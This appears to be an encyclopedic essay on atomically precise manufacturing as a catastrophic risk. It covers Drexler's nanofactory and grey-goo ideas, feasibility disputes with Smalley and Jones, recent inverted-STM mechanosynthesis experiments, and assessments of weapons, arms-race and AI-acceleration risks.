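# Atomically precise manufacturing as a catastrophic risk

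## What atomically precise manufacturing is, and how it left grey goo behind

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed technology for making things, up to objects of everyday size, with molecular machinery that controls where each chemical bond forms. Nobody has built it. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler has worked on the idea since the late 1970s, and for most of its history it was called nanotechnology or molecular nanotechnology. It entered discussions of global catastrophe in 1986, when Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that molecular machines able to copy themselves might overrun the living world, a scenario that became famous as "grey goo". Drexler has since abandoned that kind of machine and most of his early vocabulary, so readers of this literature have to check which kind of machine an author means.

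### How a nanofactory would work

Drexler now proposes a nanofactory, a fixed, programmable factory, perhaps the size of a desktop printer, whose working parts are molecular machines. The smallest of these would measure tens to hundreds of nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre, a few atoms wide). He described the manufacturing process in an interview with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which published its notes as *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015).

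Production starts with feedstock, which consists of small, cheap molecules containing common elements such as carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. The factory purifies the feedstock, and devices that each bind one particular kind of molecule take hold of it. From then on, everything moves on conveyors driven by tiny motors and gears. The interior has no liquid for molecules to drift through, and *From Feynman to Nanofactories*, an outline by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, describes it as a vacuum.

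A tool then brings a reactive fragment of a molecule up against a half-built part at a chosen spot, and the two bond. This is called mechanosynthesis, a term that *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) applies to any process in which mechanically constrained motion brings reactive molecules together in a controlled order and arrangement. The reactions are ordinary chemistry, but the tool controls where they happen. If a large molecule has a hundred similar hydrogen atoms on its surface, a chemist stirring a flask can seldom replace just one of them, because the reacting molecules collide at random. A tool that holds the fragment against one site keeps it away from the other ninety-nine. In Drexler's scheme, atoms travel inside molecules and chemical forces form the bonds, so he objects to the popular picture of tiny fingers picking up single atoms.

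The first parts are only nanometres across. Slightly larger devices join them into blocks, still larger devices join the blocks, and so on up to the finished product. Drexler and Pamlin expect tens of such stages, with the parts growing about a billionfold in length from first to last. Above the molecular level, the factory only fits parts together, without casting, machining or etching. A data file specifies the product, as with a 3D printer. Each mechanism is specialised for particular inputs because that makes it faster, and the factory can make a range of products because it contains many kinds of mechanism. It can make only what its programming language can describe, which could include the parts of another nanofactory.

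The ribosome, found in every living cell, is a programmable machine of roughly this sort. It reads a strand of messenger RNA (a working copy of a gene). For each instruction, it accepts one amino acid, delivered by a carrier called transfer RNA, and holds it at the end of a growing chain while the bond forms. Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, notes that ribosomes demonstrate each of the basic operations APM needs, though in a very different setting.

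The differences are large, and Drexler himself listed several in 1986. A ribosome handles little besides amino acids, and it can add them only to the end of a chain, which then folds by itself in water into a fairly soft object. Protein machines, as Drexler put it, "quit when dried, freeze when chilled, and cook when heated." No cell makes diamond fibre. Drexler and Pamlin add that a cell relies on diffusion to bring its parts together, whereas a nanofactory would use conveyors, and that the advanced factories they have in mind would contain no biological material. So the ribosome is good evidence that molecular machinery can build things by following a program, but much weaker evidence that stiff machinery could do the same in dry conditions.

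### The assembler and grey goo

The physicist Richard Feynman asked in 1959 what people could make if they could arrange atoms one by one. Drexler took up the question in a 1981 paper, which proposed designing proteins as the first machine parts, and then in *Engines of Creation*, a book for general readers. The book's central device is the assembler. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compare it to an industrial robot that holds reactive molecules and so controls when and where they react. Drexler pictured a box supporting a stubby arm a hundred atoms long, with a tape reader behind it to supply instructions. He wrote that assemblers could build almost anything, including more assemblers. This programme is loosely called "molecular nanotechnology", a term that Open Philanthropy's review of the subject associates with very small, mobile assemblers.

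In chapter 4, Drexler estimated how fast they could multiply. He put one arm at about a million atoms and a complete self-copying system, with several arms, tape readers, chemical processors and a simple mechanical computer, at less than 150 million, which he raised to a billion to be safe. Assembling a million atoms a second, the system would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as fast as a bacterium under good conditions. Because every copy also makes copies, the number doubles each time. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion replicators, whereas the original alone would have made only 36. They would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two if they had enough chemicals, but their supply would run out long before then.

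The goo passage comes seven chapters later and imagines the machines outside the bottle. Drexler described artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s, that could crowd out real vegetation, and tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that could blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. These replicators would not have to be grey or gooey. He liked the name "grey goo" because it emphasised that a replicator could outcompete all life and still be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass.

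The rest of that chapter is less alarming than its reputation suggests. Drexler thought that containing simple replicators would be "no great challenge". Engineers could give them counters that stop them after a set number of copies, or make them depend on a synthetic "vitamin" that exists only in the laboratory. They could also keep replicators from evolving by writing their instructions so that a mutation breaks the machine instead of altering it slightly. Theft and abuse worried him more, because designers would then face intelligent opponents. He also expected a period when people could build dangerous replicators but not yet the defences against them, because the replicators would be simpler, as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system.

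### From assembler to factory

Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral work at MIT, replaced the free-moving assembler with factory machinery. *Book Review* (2018), a blog post about his later work, gives the engineering reasons. Heat makes molecules jiggle, and a tube around a molecule restrains it far better than an arm holding it at one end. A conveyor line also builds the order of operations into its layout, so the individual machine needs no computer, which accounted for about 100 million of the 150 million atoms in the 1986 parts list.

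Nanofactories have more in common with the earlier replicators than the usual account suggests. *Engines of Creation* already describes replicators that look like "factories shrunk to cellular size", with conveyor belts inside and assembler arms outside for building replicas. In the later nanofactory design, the machines can't operate independently. They stay fixed in place and rely on the surrounding installation for power, cooling, purified feedstock and control signals.

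In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, director of research at a think tank called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that molecular manufacturing does not need the self-replicating machines behind the grey goo scenario. People had assumed that it did, because they thought only something that multiplies could get from one microscopic device to tons of output. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summed up the paper as saying that systems which do not replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient for the job.

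They argue that manufacturing capacity can grow without a free-living replicator. A factory can make the parts for a second factory, and the two can then make two more, doubling capacity each time. According to Rincon (2004), in *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'*, Drexler stressed that tiny machines need close control to work efficiently, and a free-roaming swarm is hard to control. A free-living replicator would also have to carry its own fuel system, chemical plant and instructions, whereas a factory supplies these to its machines from outside. University of Toronto Magazine reports the argument that natural materials are too chemically varied for one replicator to live on everything, with a dandelion and a lion as the examples.

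If this is right, a fault in a nanofactory would only break the nanofactory. A part that came loose would have no feedstock or power, and no means of finding either. To make grey goo, someone would have to deliberately design a quite different machine, which would be of no use to a manufacturer. Drexler still held this view in 2015, when he told Open Philanthropy that the scenario "has nothing to do with" factory-style machinery and that people would have to make any dangerous product intentionally.

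Neither man claimed that physics forbids runaway replicators. When the paper came out, Drexler said they were possible in theory, though not with the tools of the day. Phoenix's organisation, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, likewise described grey goo in *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* as "now considered unlikely, but still possible". A later summary, the Foresight Institute's *A bird’s-eye view of half a century of nanotechnology*, credits Phoenix and Drexler with putting to rest only the idea that an all-devouring goo could be created by accident.

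That qualification matters because most of the argument concerns what a sensible manufacturer would want to build, and it has little force against someone who wants a replicator for its own sake. The point about food is a physical one, but it counts mainly against the omnivorous "bacteria" that Drexler described in 1986. It is much weaker against his artificial "plants", which would live on sunlight and simple materials, and Drexler himself expects that a nanofactory could draw carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen from the atmosphere. The remaining concern is therefore deliberate construction rather than an accident. In his 2004 article, Drexler called the goo story "an obsolete distraction" and thought it drew attention away from more serious questions, such as what states might do with cheap and powerful weapons.

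### Why Drexler changed the name

By then the word "nanotechnology" had also become confusing. In the 1990s it still largely meant Drexler's programme, and according to Drexler and Pamlin, excitement about that programme helped win political support for the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research effort that began in 2001. But the initiative defined its field by size. Anything with features of up to 100 nanometres could qualify, including irregular particles that contain tens of millions of atoms in no particular arrangement. Carbon nanotubes, folded DNA structures and scanning tunnelling microscopes all count under this definition. Open Philanthropy distinguishes them from APM on the ground that none of them allows programmable manufacture of large objects.

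Popular culture, meanwhile, had come to associate nanotechnology with nanobots. In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), swarms of them attack people. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* describes the resulting confusion over the word "nanotechnology", which makes materials scientists think of nanotubes and chip factories, and some science fiction fans think of a devouring swarm, while Drexler means something closer to a very fast 3D printer.

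In *Radical Abundance* (2013), he responded by replacing the word "nanotechnology" with "atomically precise manufacturing", which he defined as using machinery that works by means of nanoscale devices to build products with atomic precision. "Nanotechnology" had become "too broad and flexible", he explained that autumn in an interview, the University of Groningen's *The solution to all our problems* (2013). The new term was close in meaning to "molecular manufacturing", the usual name a decade earlier, but had the advantage that sellers of products such as nano-creams were unlikely to adopt it.

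Drexler says other people took his word, "nanotechnology", and the money that came with it. In *The Once & Future Nano King*, the historian of technology McCray (2013) instead describes a growing rift with mainstream researchers, who found Drexler's ideas too fanciful and gradually pushed him aside. Drexler's public dispute with the chemist Richard Smalley contributed to this. When President George W. Bush signed a nanotechnology research act in 2003, Drexler was not among the guests in the Oval Office. Three years later, the physicist Richard Jones remarked that Drexler's name couldn't be mentioned in polite society. McCray agrees that the word had become too politicised to be useful, but he puts much of the blame on Drexler's own writings. He also finds that the new label, "atomically precise manufacturing", still covers the old programme of building things atom by atom.

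*Book Review* says more bluntly that the public thinks of nanobots because *Engines of Creation* described them and far more people can read that book than *Nanosystems*. The reviewer expected *Radical Abundance* to admit this and explain why nanobots don't work, but found only "eye rolling".

McCray is kinder to Drexler on this point, calling the nanobot a popular image that Drexler avoided. Drexler's 1986 text supports the reviewer. In its showpiece example, workers grow a rocket engine in a vat of fluid, which is milky because it contains many assemblers smaller than bacteria. These snag one another, link up, build the engine and float away when they are done. Drexler did admit a little in 2004, when Rincon reported him as saying that he had underestimated the effect his warning would have, so the complaint applies more to his 2013 book than to his statements as a whole.

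The new name has had mixed success. The reviewer doubted that it would catch on, and the economist Robin Hanson kept writing "nanotech" in *My Critique Of Drexler*. Drexler himself has kept adjusting the name, though it still refers to the factory. With Pamlin he wrote of "high-throughput" APM, to distinguish mature factories from the ribosome-like devices that might come first. His more recent essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, uses "atomically-precise mass fabrication" and "generative nanotechnology". The second term brings back "nanotechnology", which he had given up, and adds "generative" to exclude inert nanomaterials.

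## Whether it can be built

Drexler made the technical case for APM in *Nanosystems* (1992), and most of the argument about feasibility concerns its claims. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) reproduces the list of capabilities that opens the book. Each molecular device would perform more than a million mechanosynthetic operations a second, and a factory full of them would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). A production system could double its own capital stock in the same time. These figures are calculated, since nobody could build any of the machines when the book was published.

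A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a factory that assembles it atom by atom in 10,000 seconds has to place 5 × 10²¹ atoms every second. A device that performs a million operations a second, placing one atom each time, would take 1.6 trillion years to assemble the kilogram alone. The factory would therefore need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices (five million billion) working in parallel.

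This is less absurd than it looks, because the devices are so small. If each contained a million atoms, Drexler's 1986 figure for an assembler arm, together they would weigh about a tenth of a gram. Starting from a single device, 53 doublings at 10,000 seconds each would produce them all in about six days. The claims are consistent with one another, but they depend on very fast operations that almost never fail, and on factories that can make their own working parts.

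### The dispute with Smalley

The best-known objection came from Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes. In Scientific American in 2001, he argued that every chemical reaction involves several atoms moving at once, so a machine would need a "finger" to control each one, and these fingers would not all fit into a space a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would bond to the finger carrying it and not come off in the right place.

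Chemical & Engineering News then published an exchange of letters between the two men, introduced by its editor, as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to steer the molecule as a whole, as enzymes and ribosomes do.

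Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry and changed his objection. He pointed out that enzymes work in water, and that no living thing makes a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler's machines worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that positioning alone prevents many unwanted reactions, because it keeps reactive molecules away from the wrong sites. Where a reaction still gave the wrong product, an engineer could choose different reactants or a different thing to build. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together along a few directions would usually produce a reaction other than the intended one. He had seen no convincing argument that the reactions that did work would amount to more than "a very, very short list".

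Smalley's objection about fingers was weak, since Drexler's design has none. His objection that only a short list of reactions would work was much stronger, and only experiments could answer it. Drexler had calculations to set against Smalley's experience, as a chemist, of reactions going wrong. None of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed a decade later suggested that the exchange had settled whether APM is feasible.

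### Doubts about the machinery

Even if the chemistry works, the factory still needs gears, bearings and motors. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, thought Drexler's proposals were vulnerable here, and listed his reasons in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines.

One difficulty is that the parts may not keep their designed shape. Designers draw molecular gears with software that assumes the atoms will stay where they are drawn. Real surfaces often rearrange themselves, and some small diamond clusters end up with a graphite-like coating. Another difficulty is that heat makes parts wobble. A calculation in *Nanosystems* shows that the tip of a positioning arm would wobble by less than the width of an atom. Jones accepted Drexler's method but noted that Drexler had applied it only to the arm, and that the mountings in a real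 machine would wobble too.

He also thought Drexler had underestimated friction. The estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low where simulations allowed a direct comparison. A nanofactory has a vast internal surface and runs at high power (the book's opening list includes cooling for a cubic centimetre of machinery that gives off about 100 kilowatts). Even modest friction could therefore heat the parts enough to make them rearrange. Finally, the interior must admit feedstock while keeping out practically all water and oxygen. Living cells have selective pumps, but these are flexible and let some of the wrong molecules through. One reader replied that ordinary industrial equipment could purify the feedstock before it reached the factory. That would help with the raw material but would still leave the problem of getting products out.

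Jones offered his objections as research questions. In the comments, he wrote that if he were refereeing a $50 million proposal to develop the technology, he would reject it but recommend $2 million for preliminary studies of his objections.

A US National Academies committee had reached a similar position in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). Congress had asked the Academies to study whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing, and the committee also considered Drexler's proposals. It wrote that to make large objects, the machinery he proposed would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect thermodynamic efficiency, meaning that it could waste hardly any energy. Theorists could calculate these quantities, but the values that real systems would attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

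The committee thought too few of the ideas underlying Drexler's calculations had experimental support, though it did not identify a specific mistake in the calculations. It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which proved right, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. It recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to something measurable.

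### Hard and soft routes

Researchers have proposed two ways to begin. In the hard route, they try to turn scanning-probe microscopes, which can image and move single atoms, into tools for building stiff structures directly. The soft route starts from molecules such as proteins and DNA that fold into chosen shapes in water. This route may be faster because many copies can assemble at once, and AI protein design may shorten it.

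Drexler prefers the soft route, although the factory he ultimately wants is dry and hard. Open Philanthropy describes his idea for an early machine, a molecular 3D printer that works in solution. Stepper motors controlled by light would move its head about a nanometre at a time. The head would uncover chosen sites on a surface, where building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach. This printer would be too floppy to position small molecules exactly, but Drexler expects such machines to help build stiffer ones, and so on until the factory no longer needs water.

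Jones also favours starting with soft machinery, but doubts that it leads to the hard kind. In his blog post he called the two environments completely incompatible and wrote that he didn't see how the transition could happen. He was a little more cautious in *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), an interview that the charity evaluator GiveWell conducted for Open Philanthropy's review, where he said that the path was completely unclear but that he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. His objection is that Drexler has no plan for this step, which is a good reason to expect slow progress but doesn't show that the goal is impossible.

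Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who works with scanning probes, was more hopeful about the hard route. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), he said APM was probably feasible in principle, but only for a fairly narrow set of materials. He thought silicon was more promising than diamond because large, flat, nearly perfect silicon surfaces are easier to prepare. Open Philanthropy was unsure how much his view differed from that of Drexler, who also has only a limited range of materials in mind.

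The larger disagreement was about how long APM would take. Drexler and Chris Phoenix thought that a dangerous or socially transformative form might be possible within a decade, given enough money and agreement on how to proceed. Moriarty guessed, optimistically, that it would take about 30 years just to build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom, using a method that would not scale up. One obstacle he mentioned was that researchers could not adequately control the chemistry at the very end of the microscope's tip. Eleven years later, a company in Ottawa reported a way around that problem.

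### The inverted microscope

CBN Nano Technologies wants to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing, with funding from the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government. Its papers have many co-authors, including Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip across a surface, almost touching it. A voltage drives a small current across the gap, and because the current changes steeply with distance, the microscope can map individual atoms. Researchers often prepare the tip by touching it to the surface, which leaves its last few atoms in an unknown arrangement. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the tip for chemistry.

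Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) swapped the roles of probe and surface in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. Their moving probe is a silicon pyramid, which they heat to 1,200 °C until its top becomes a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across. Molecules of known structure are scattered on the silicon surface below. When the probe passes over one, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and images the terrace, which is also where the researchers build. They can work on a spot with one molecule, then move the probe over a fresh one to inspect the result or carry out the next step.

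Each molecule is therefore both a tool and a tip. Its body is a small rigid cage, mostly of carbon, with a germanium atom at the top and three legs that bond to the silicon below. The germanium carries a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. Raising the voltage removes the iodine and exposes a highly reactive carbon atom.

In their December 2025 paper, Barrera and colleagues used this tool to pull single hydrogen atoms off the probe. They set the voltage to zero, so that no current flowed, and brought the tool and the probe together in small steps. According to their calculations, an energy barrier blocks the reaction at a distance and vanishes as the gap closes. The tool removed the chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

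### Adding carbon and removing silicon

Building requires adding material as well. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they could leave the two-carbon fragment at a chosen place. They worked at 4 K (−269 °C) on silicon covered with hydrogen. First they removed two neighbouring hydrogen atoms, leaving two silicon atoms free to bond. Then they lined up the tool with the gap, switched off the voltage and moved the two sides together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the fragment, taking a new image after each step.

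Once the fragment bonds to the silicon, it links the tool to the building site, and pulling the tool away stretches the whole chain. The fragment stays on the silicon if the bond between germanium and carbon breaks, but comes away with the tool if the new bond between carbon and silicon breaks instead. The silicon atom could also come out of the crystal, although on this surface its three bonds to neighboring atoms almost always held.

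In practice the germanium bond usually broke, and the calculations do not explain why. They put its strength at 5.200 electronvolts and that of the carbon-silicon bond at 5.139, a small difference that, if anything, would favour breaking the carbon-silicon bond instead. The evidence that the fragment tends to stay on the silicon is therefore experimental. Simulations suggest that the fragment's free end then tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom, which fixes the fragment at both ends.

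The team then built a small pattern in four steps. They placed two fragments side by side and added another fragment to each, producing two chains of four carbon atoms.

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a two-carbon fragment | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second one beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% |

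They also arranged nine fragments, 18 carbon atoms in all, in an X. The fragments stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 K. In nine of the 351 attempts, the tool picked up a nearby hydrogen atom instead of delivering its carbon, which was the most common identifiable failure.

On bare silicon, the same tool was far less selective. A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026), reported that the tool left its carbon on the surface in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. It often pulled out a silicon atom instead, and even when the transfer succeeded, the carbon could settle in more than one position. This limited the team to about five planned steps in a row.

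They then designed a different tool for removing silicon on purpose. It has a carbon atom in place of the germanium, which binds the fragment more strongly to the tool, and its legs are shorter. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 K and in 100 of 100 at 77 K, about the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and never left any carbon behind. The team used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they picked it up with another tool molecule, a simple form of error correction.

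These papers all come from one company, which has filed patents on the work and keeps the underlying data private. The researchers identify what they have made mainly by comparing their images with simulated ones. The match is good for the two-carbon fragment, but the images of the four-carbon chain lack a feature that the simulation predicts, which Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary from outside the company, lists independent replication as an open question. Biostasis is hardly neutral, since it writes for people interested in cryonics, who hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies, but it is careful not to overstate the results.

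### How errors add up

A 93% success rate is impressive for single-molecule chemistry but very poor for manufacturing. Multiplying the four rates in the table gives about a 70% chance of completing the eight-carbon pattern without a mistake. If every step succeeded 93.4% of the time, the rate for placing a first fragment, a 100-step sequence would come out right about 0.1% of the time. For a million-step part to have even a 50% chance of being perfect, each step could fail no more than about seven times in ten million.

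The silicon-removing tool's perfect scores don't show that level of reliability either, because a tool that fails around 3% of the time could still succeed 100 times in a row.

Factories don't have to get everything right the first time, however. As the National Research Council pointed out, practical manufacturing systems sort and purify components before joining them. If each step worked 99.9% of the time, a 100-step part would be perfect about nine times in ten, and the factory could discard the rest. It could also repair mistakes, as Blue and colleagues did with their stray silicon atom. But they found that atom by scanning the surface, and a factory performing a million operations a second could hardly stop to scan after each one. A nanofactory would need either far more reliable reactions or a much faster way to detect bad parts.

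### What remains of Smalley's objection

The experiments largely answer Smalley's claim that simple mechanical motion cannot produce precise chemistry. CBN's tools work in a vacuum, without enzymes or water, and a straight approach and retreat drives the reaction. The fragment sticks to the tool but still comes off where the researchers want it. Biostasis seems right to conclude that, in these limited systems, fat and sticky fingers are design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions.

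Smalley's claim that the surrounding atoms matter is better supported. The same tool succeeded 93% of the time on a prepared site but only 54% of the time on bare silicon, and Cowie and colleagues write that control depends as much on preparing the site as on choosing the tool. Smalley's claim of a "very, very short list" of reactions has not been refuted either. So far the list consists of removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and attaching one kind of carbon fragment to silicon or to another such fragment. Drexler's factory would need many more reactions, and he claimed they would be as reliable as digital switching in a computer.

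Most of what *Nanosystems* requires beyond the basic reaction is still undemonstrated. Each device would have to make a million transfers a second. If a transfer in the experiments took one minute, that would be 60 million times faster. The researchers also use only one molecule on one site at a time, whereas a factory would need its 5 × 10¹⁵ devices to run together. They have not shown how to reload a tool either. After a transfer they move on to a fresh molecule, while a working device would have to pick up a new fragment each time.

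The products are small and nearly flat, and the longest carbon chain has four atoms. Moriarty's milestone of a small three-dimensional object has therefore not been reached, although his preference for silicon looks sound. Jones's questions about friction, motors and surfaces that rearrange themselves also remain unanswered. None of the experiments includes a moving machine part, and working at 4 K and 77 K avoids much of the thermal motion that worried him.

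Self-copying is even further off. Mechanosynthesis has not yet produced any part of the equipment that performs it. CBN's chemists make the tool molecules by conventional synthesis, and the probes come from ordinary silicon processing.

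## How it could cause a catastrophe, and how much priority it has been given

If engineers built a working nanofactory, the main danger would come from what people chose to make with it. A nanofactory could make anything modern industry makes and much else, including more nanofactories. Open Philanthropy put weapons first among the risks in its 2015 report. Drexler and Phoenix both thought these risks were more likely than grey goo and would arrive sooner.

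### Factories that make factories

A country that wants a large arsenal today needs a large industry, which takes years to build and is hard to hide. Self-copying factories would reduce that dependence. One kilogram of nanofactory would grow to about 1,000 tonnes in 20 doublings, which would take about 2.3 days at the rate given in *Nanosystems*, 10,000 seconds per doubling. Drexler told Open Philanthropy in a 2015 interview that he thought a metre-scale factory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds. At that rate, 20 doublings would take under six hours.

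Ben Snodin, who studied APM at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, used a much lower threshold in 2022. He counted APM as consequential if a factory could produce its own weight in three days. At that rate the same growth takes 60 days, which is still very fast by the standards of heavy industry.

All these times assume enough power and cooling. Drexler expected nanofactories to need energy on the same scale as extracting metals from ore. Smelting aluminium takes roughly 50 megajoules per kilogram. If nanofactories needed as much, the last of the fast doublings (from about 500 tonnes to 1,000 in under three hours) would draw some 2.5 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. With three-day doublings, it would draw about 100 megawatts. Growing to a single tonne would take at most 2.5 megawatts even at the fast rate, so a small workshop would be easier to hide than a whole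 industry. But even a one-tonne factory could produce weapons in large quantities, since it would make its own weight in goods every three hours.

### Weapons

Some fear that APM could let small groups, or even individuals, make weapons as destructive as nuclear bombs or engineered pathogens. Open Philanthropy guessed that new kinds of drones and equipment for enriching uranium would be among the most worrying products. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, add that APM could make arsenals smaller and easier to conceal. They are somewhat reassured that few groups want to cause global destruction and that APM might give everyone else better sensors and vaccines.

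This is less reassuring the more people have access. If ten million people each owned an unrestricted nanofactory and one in a million of them wanted to kill on a vast scale, the defences would have to stop all ten of those people.

States might also build new weapons that carry a greater risk of catastrophe than their current ones. Phoenix suggested to Open Philanthropy that APM could start an arms race, or that one nation might use force to keep another from getting it. Such an attack is more tempting if the machinery can double quickly, because a small head start then becomes a large lead. Suppose two rivals each start with one kilogram of machinery and double it every 10,000 seconds. The one that starts a day earlier will have about 400 times as much for as long as both keep growing. If doubling takes three days, it will have only 26% more. The case for pre-emption therefore depends heavily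 on doubling speeds that nobody has demonstrated.

Umbrello and Baum doubt that an arms race would follow. They point out that only ten of roughly 200 nations have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended race. They also observe that most states have been moving towards precise weapons with smaller explosions. APM would make such weapons cheaper, which might help the nuclear powers give up their warheads, although Umbrello and Baum accept that states are more likely to use precise weapons than nuclear ones.

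The history of nuclear weapons is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are difficult and expensive to build, and APM would make weapons easier and cheaper to produce. But some nuclear powers could already build many more warheads than they do, so cost can't be the only thing limiting them.

A nanofactory would also speed up weapons development. Engineers could make a prototype, test it and make a corrected version without waiting for suppliers. A rival would have less time to notice a new weapon and prepare a defence. Design and testing would still take time, so the gain would be largest for weapons that are slow to manufacture.

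### Cheaper computing

APM might also bring forward transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In his 2015 interview, Drexler estimated that APM could cut the power needed for a given computation by a factor of about a million. He described arrays of billions of processors, each one to two micrometres across and using less than a microwatt, so a billion of them would use less than a kilowatt.

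Snodin thought, very tentatively, that this effect would arrive before the new weapons. Umbrello and Baum worry that more computing power would let an AI improve itself faster, leaving people less time to train it to behave well.

This route requires APM to arrive before transformative AI. AI developers have made their progress so far on ordinary chips, and the sooner they reach transformative AI, the less APM can do to speed up its arrival.

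### Benefits and a safeguard

The same factories could reduce other risks. Umbrello and Baum give most weight to climate change, since APM might provide very cheap solar cells and cheap machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Snodin adds that a community cut off by a catastrophe could make its own medicines and equipment. Cheap, tiny surveillance sensors might reduce risk by exposing a terrorist workshop, or increase it by helping a dictatorship to last.

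Drexler's proposed safeguard is the "restricted" nanofactory, which can make only a narrow range of products, though its makers could carefully widen that range over time. He told Open Philanthropy that converting a well-designed one to make weapons would be very difficult without tools that were already as dangerous as an unrestricted factory. If that is right, households and businesses could have nanofactories without gaining a ready means of making weapons, which would address much of the worry about small groups.

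Restrictions built into APM factories do little to constrain states, because a government that develops its own factories can leave the restrictions out. Drexler called this mainly an institutional problem and conceded that current policy offers no effective way to stop independent development. He recommended that nations develop APM cooperatively and openly. He was also wary of centring the discussion on arms control, because he expected APM to ease resource pressures that might otherwise lead to war.

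### Early assessments of the risk

Concern was high in 2008. Phoenix and Treder (2008) wrote in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* that most nanoscale technologies posed no significant global danger but that molecular manufacturing "may pose several risks of global scope and high probability". In July, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the medians in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

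| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Participants rated nanotech weapons and AI as the joint most likely causes of extinction, ahead of engineered pandemics at 2% and nuclear war at 1%. They thought nanotech weapons were ten times as likely as a nanotech accident to wipe out humanity, so this group was already no longer mainly worried about accidental grey goo.

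These estimates deserve little trust. The median for extinction through all wars combined was 4%, lower than the median for nanotech weapons alone. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and warned of several likely biases. The respondents were also not a neutral sample, because they were attending a conference on catastrophes.

Open Philanthropy was much more cautious in 2015 and gave no probability. Its report was a "shallow investigation", a brief look to help it decide what to study further, and drew mainly on conversations with five people. Nick Beckstead, who wrote it, disclosed that he had previously worked with Drexler at Oxford. He concluded that APM did not yet pose a significant risk. He was unsure whether faster progress towards APM would be good or bad, and thought policy research might achieve little until experts agreed on whether the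 technology was feasible.

Umbrello and Baum were more favourable. They divided the effects of APM into wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, AI, space travel and unknown effects, and judged whether each was likely to be good or bad, without putting numbers on them. They expected the largest benefits to be for the climate and nuclear disarmament, and the largest harms to come from rogue actors and faster AI. They leaned towards a net benefit because climate change is a well-established danger, while they considered the other dangers, especially AI, more speculative. They stressed that their conclusion would reverse if the risk from rogue actors or AI turned out to be large.

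Timing weakens their reasoning, because APM can help much with climate change only if it arrives within the next few decades, and few people expect that. Solar panels have also become far cheaper since 2018 without APM. The climate benefit therefore looks smaller now than it did to Umbrello and Baum, and the concern about AI looks less speculative.

### Snodin's estimate

Snodin produced the most explicit forecast, and began by distinguishing three kinds of APM that other writers conflate. He defined "core APM" as any system of atomically precise machines that mechanically assembles small molecules. Ribosomes qualify, so core APM certainly exists. "Complex APM" is roughly Drexler's nanofactory. It becomes "consequential APM" if it can also make a wide range of high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, at the three-day rate.

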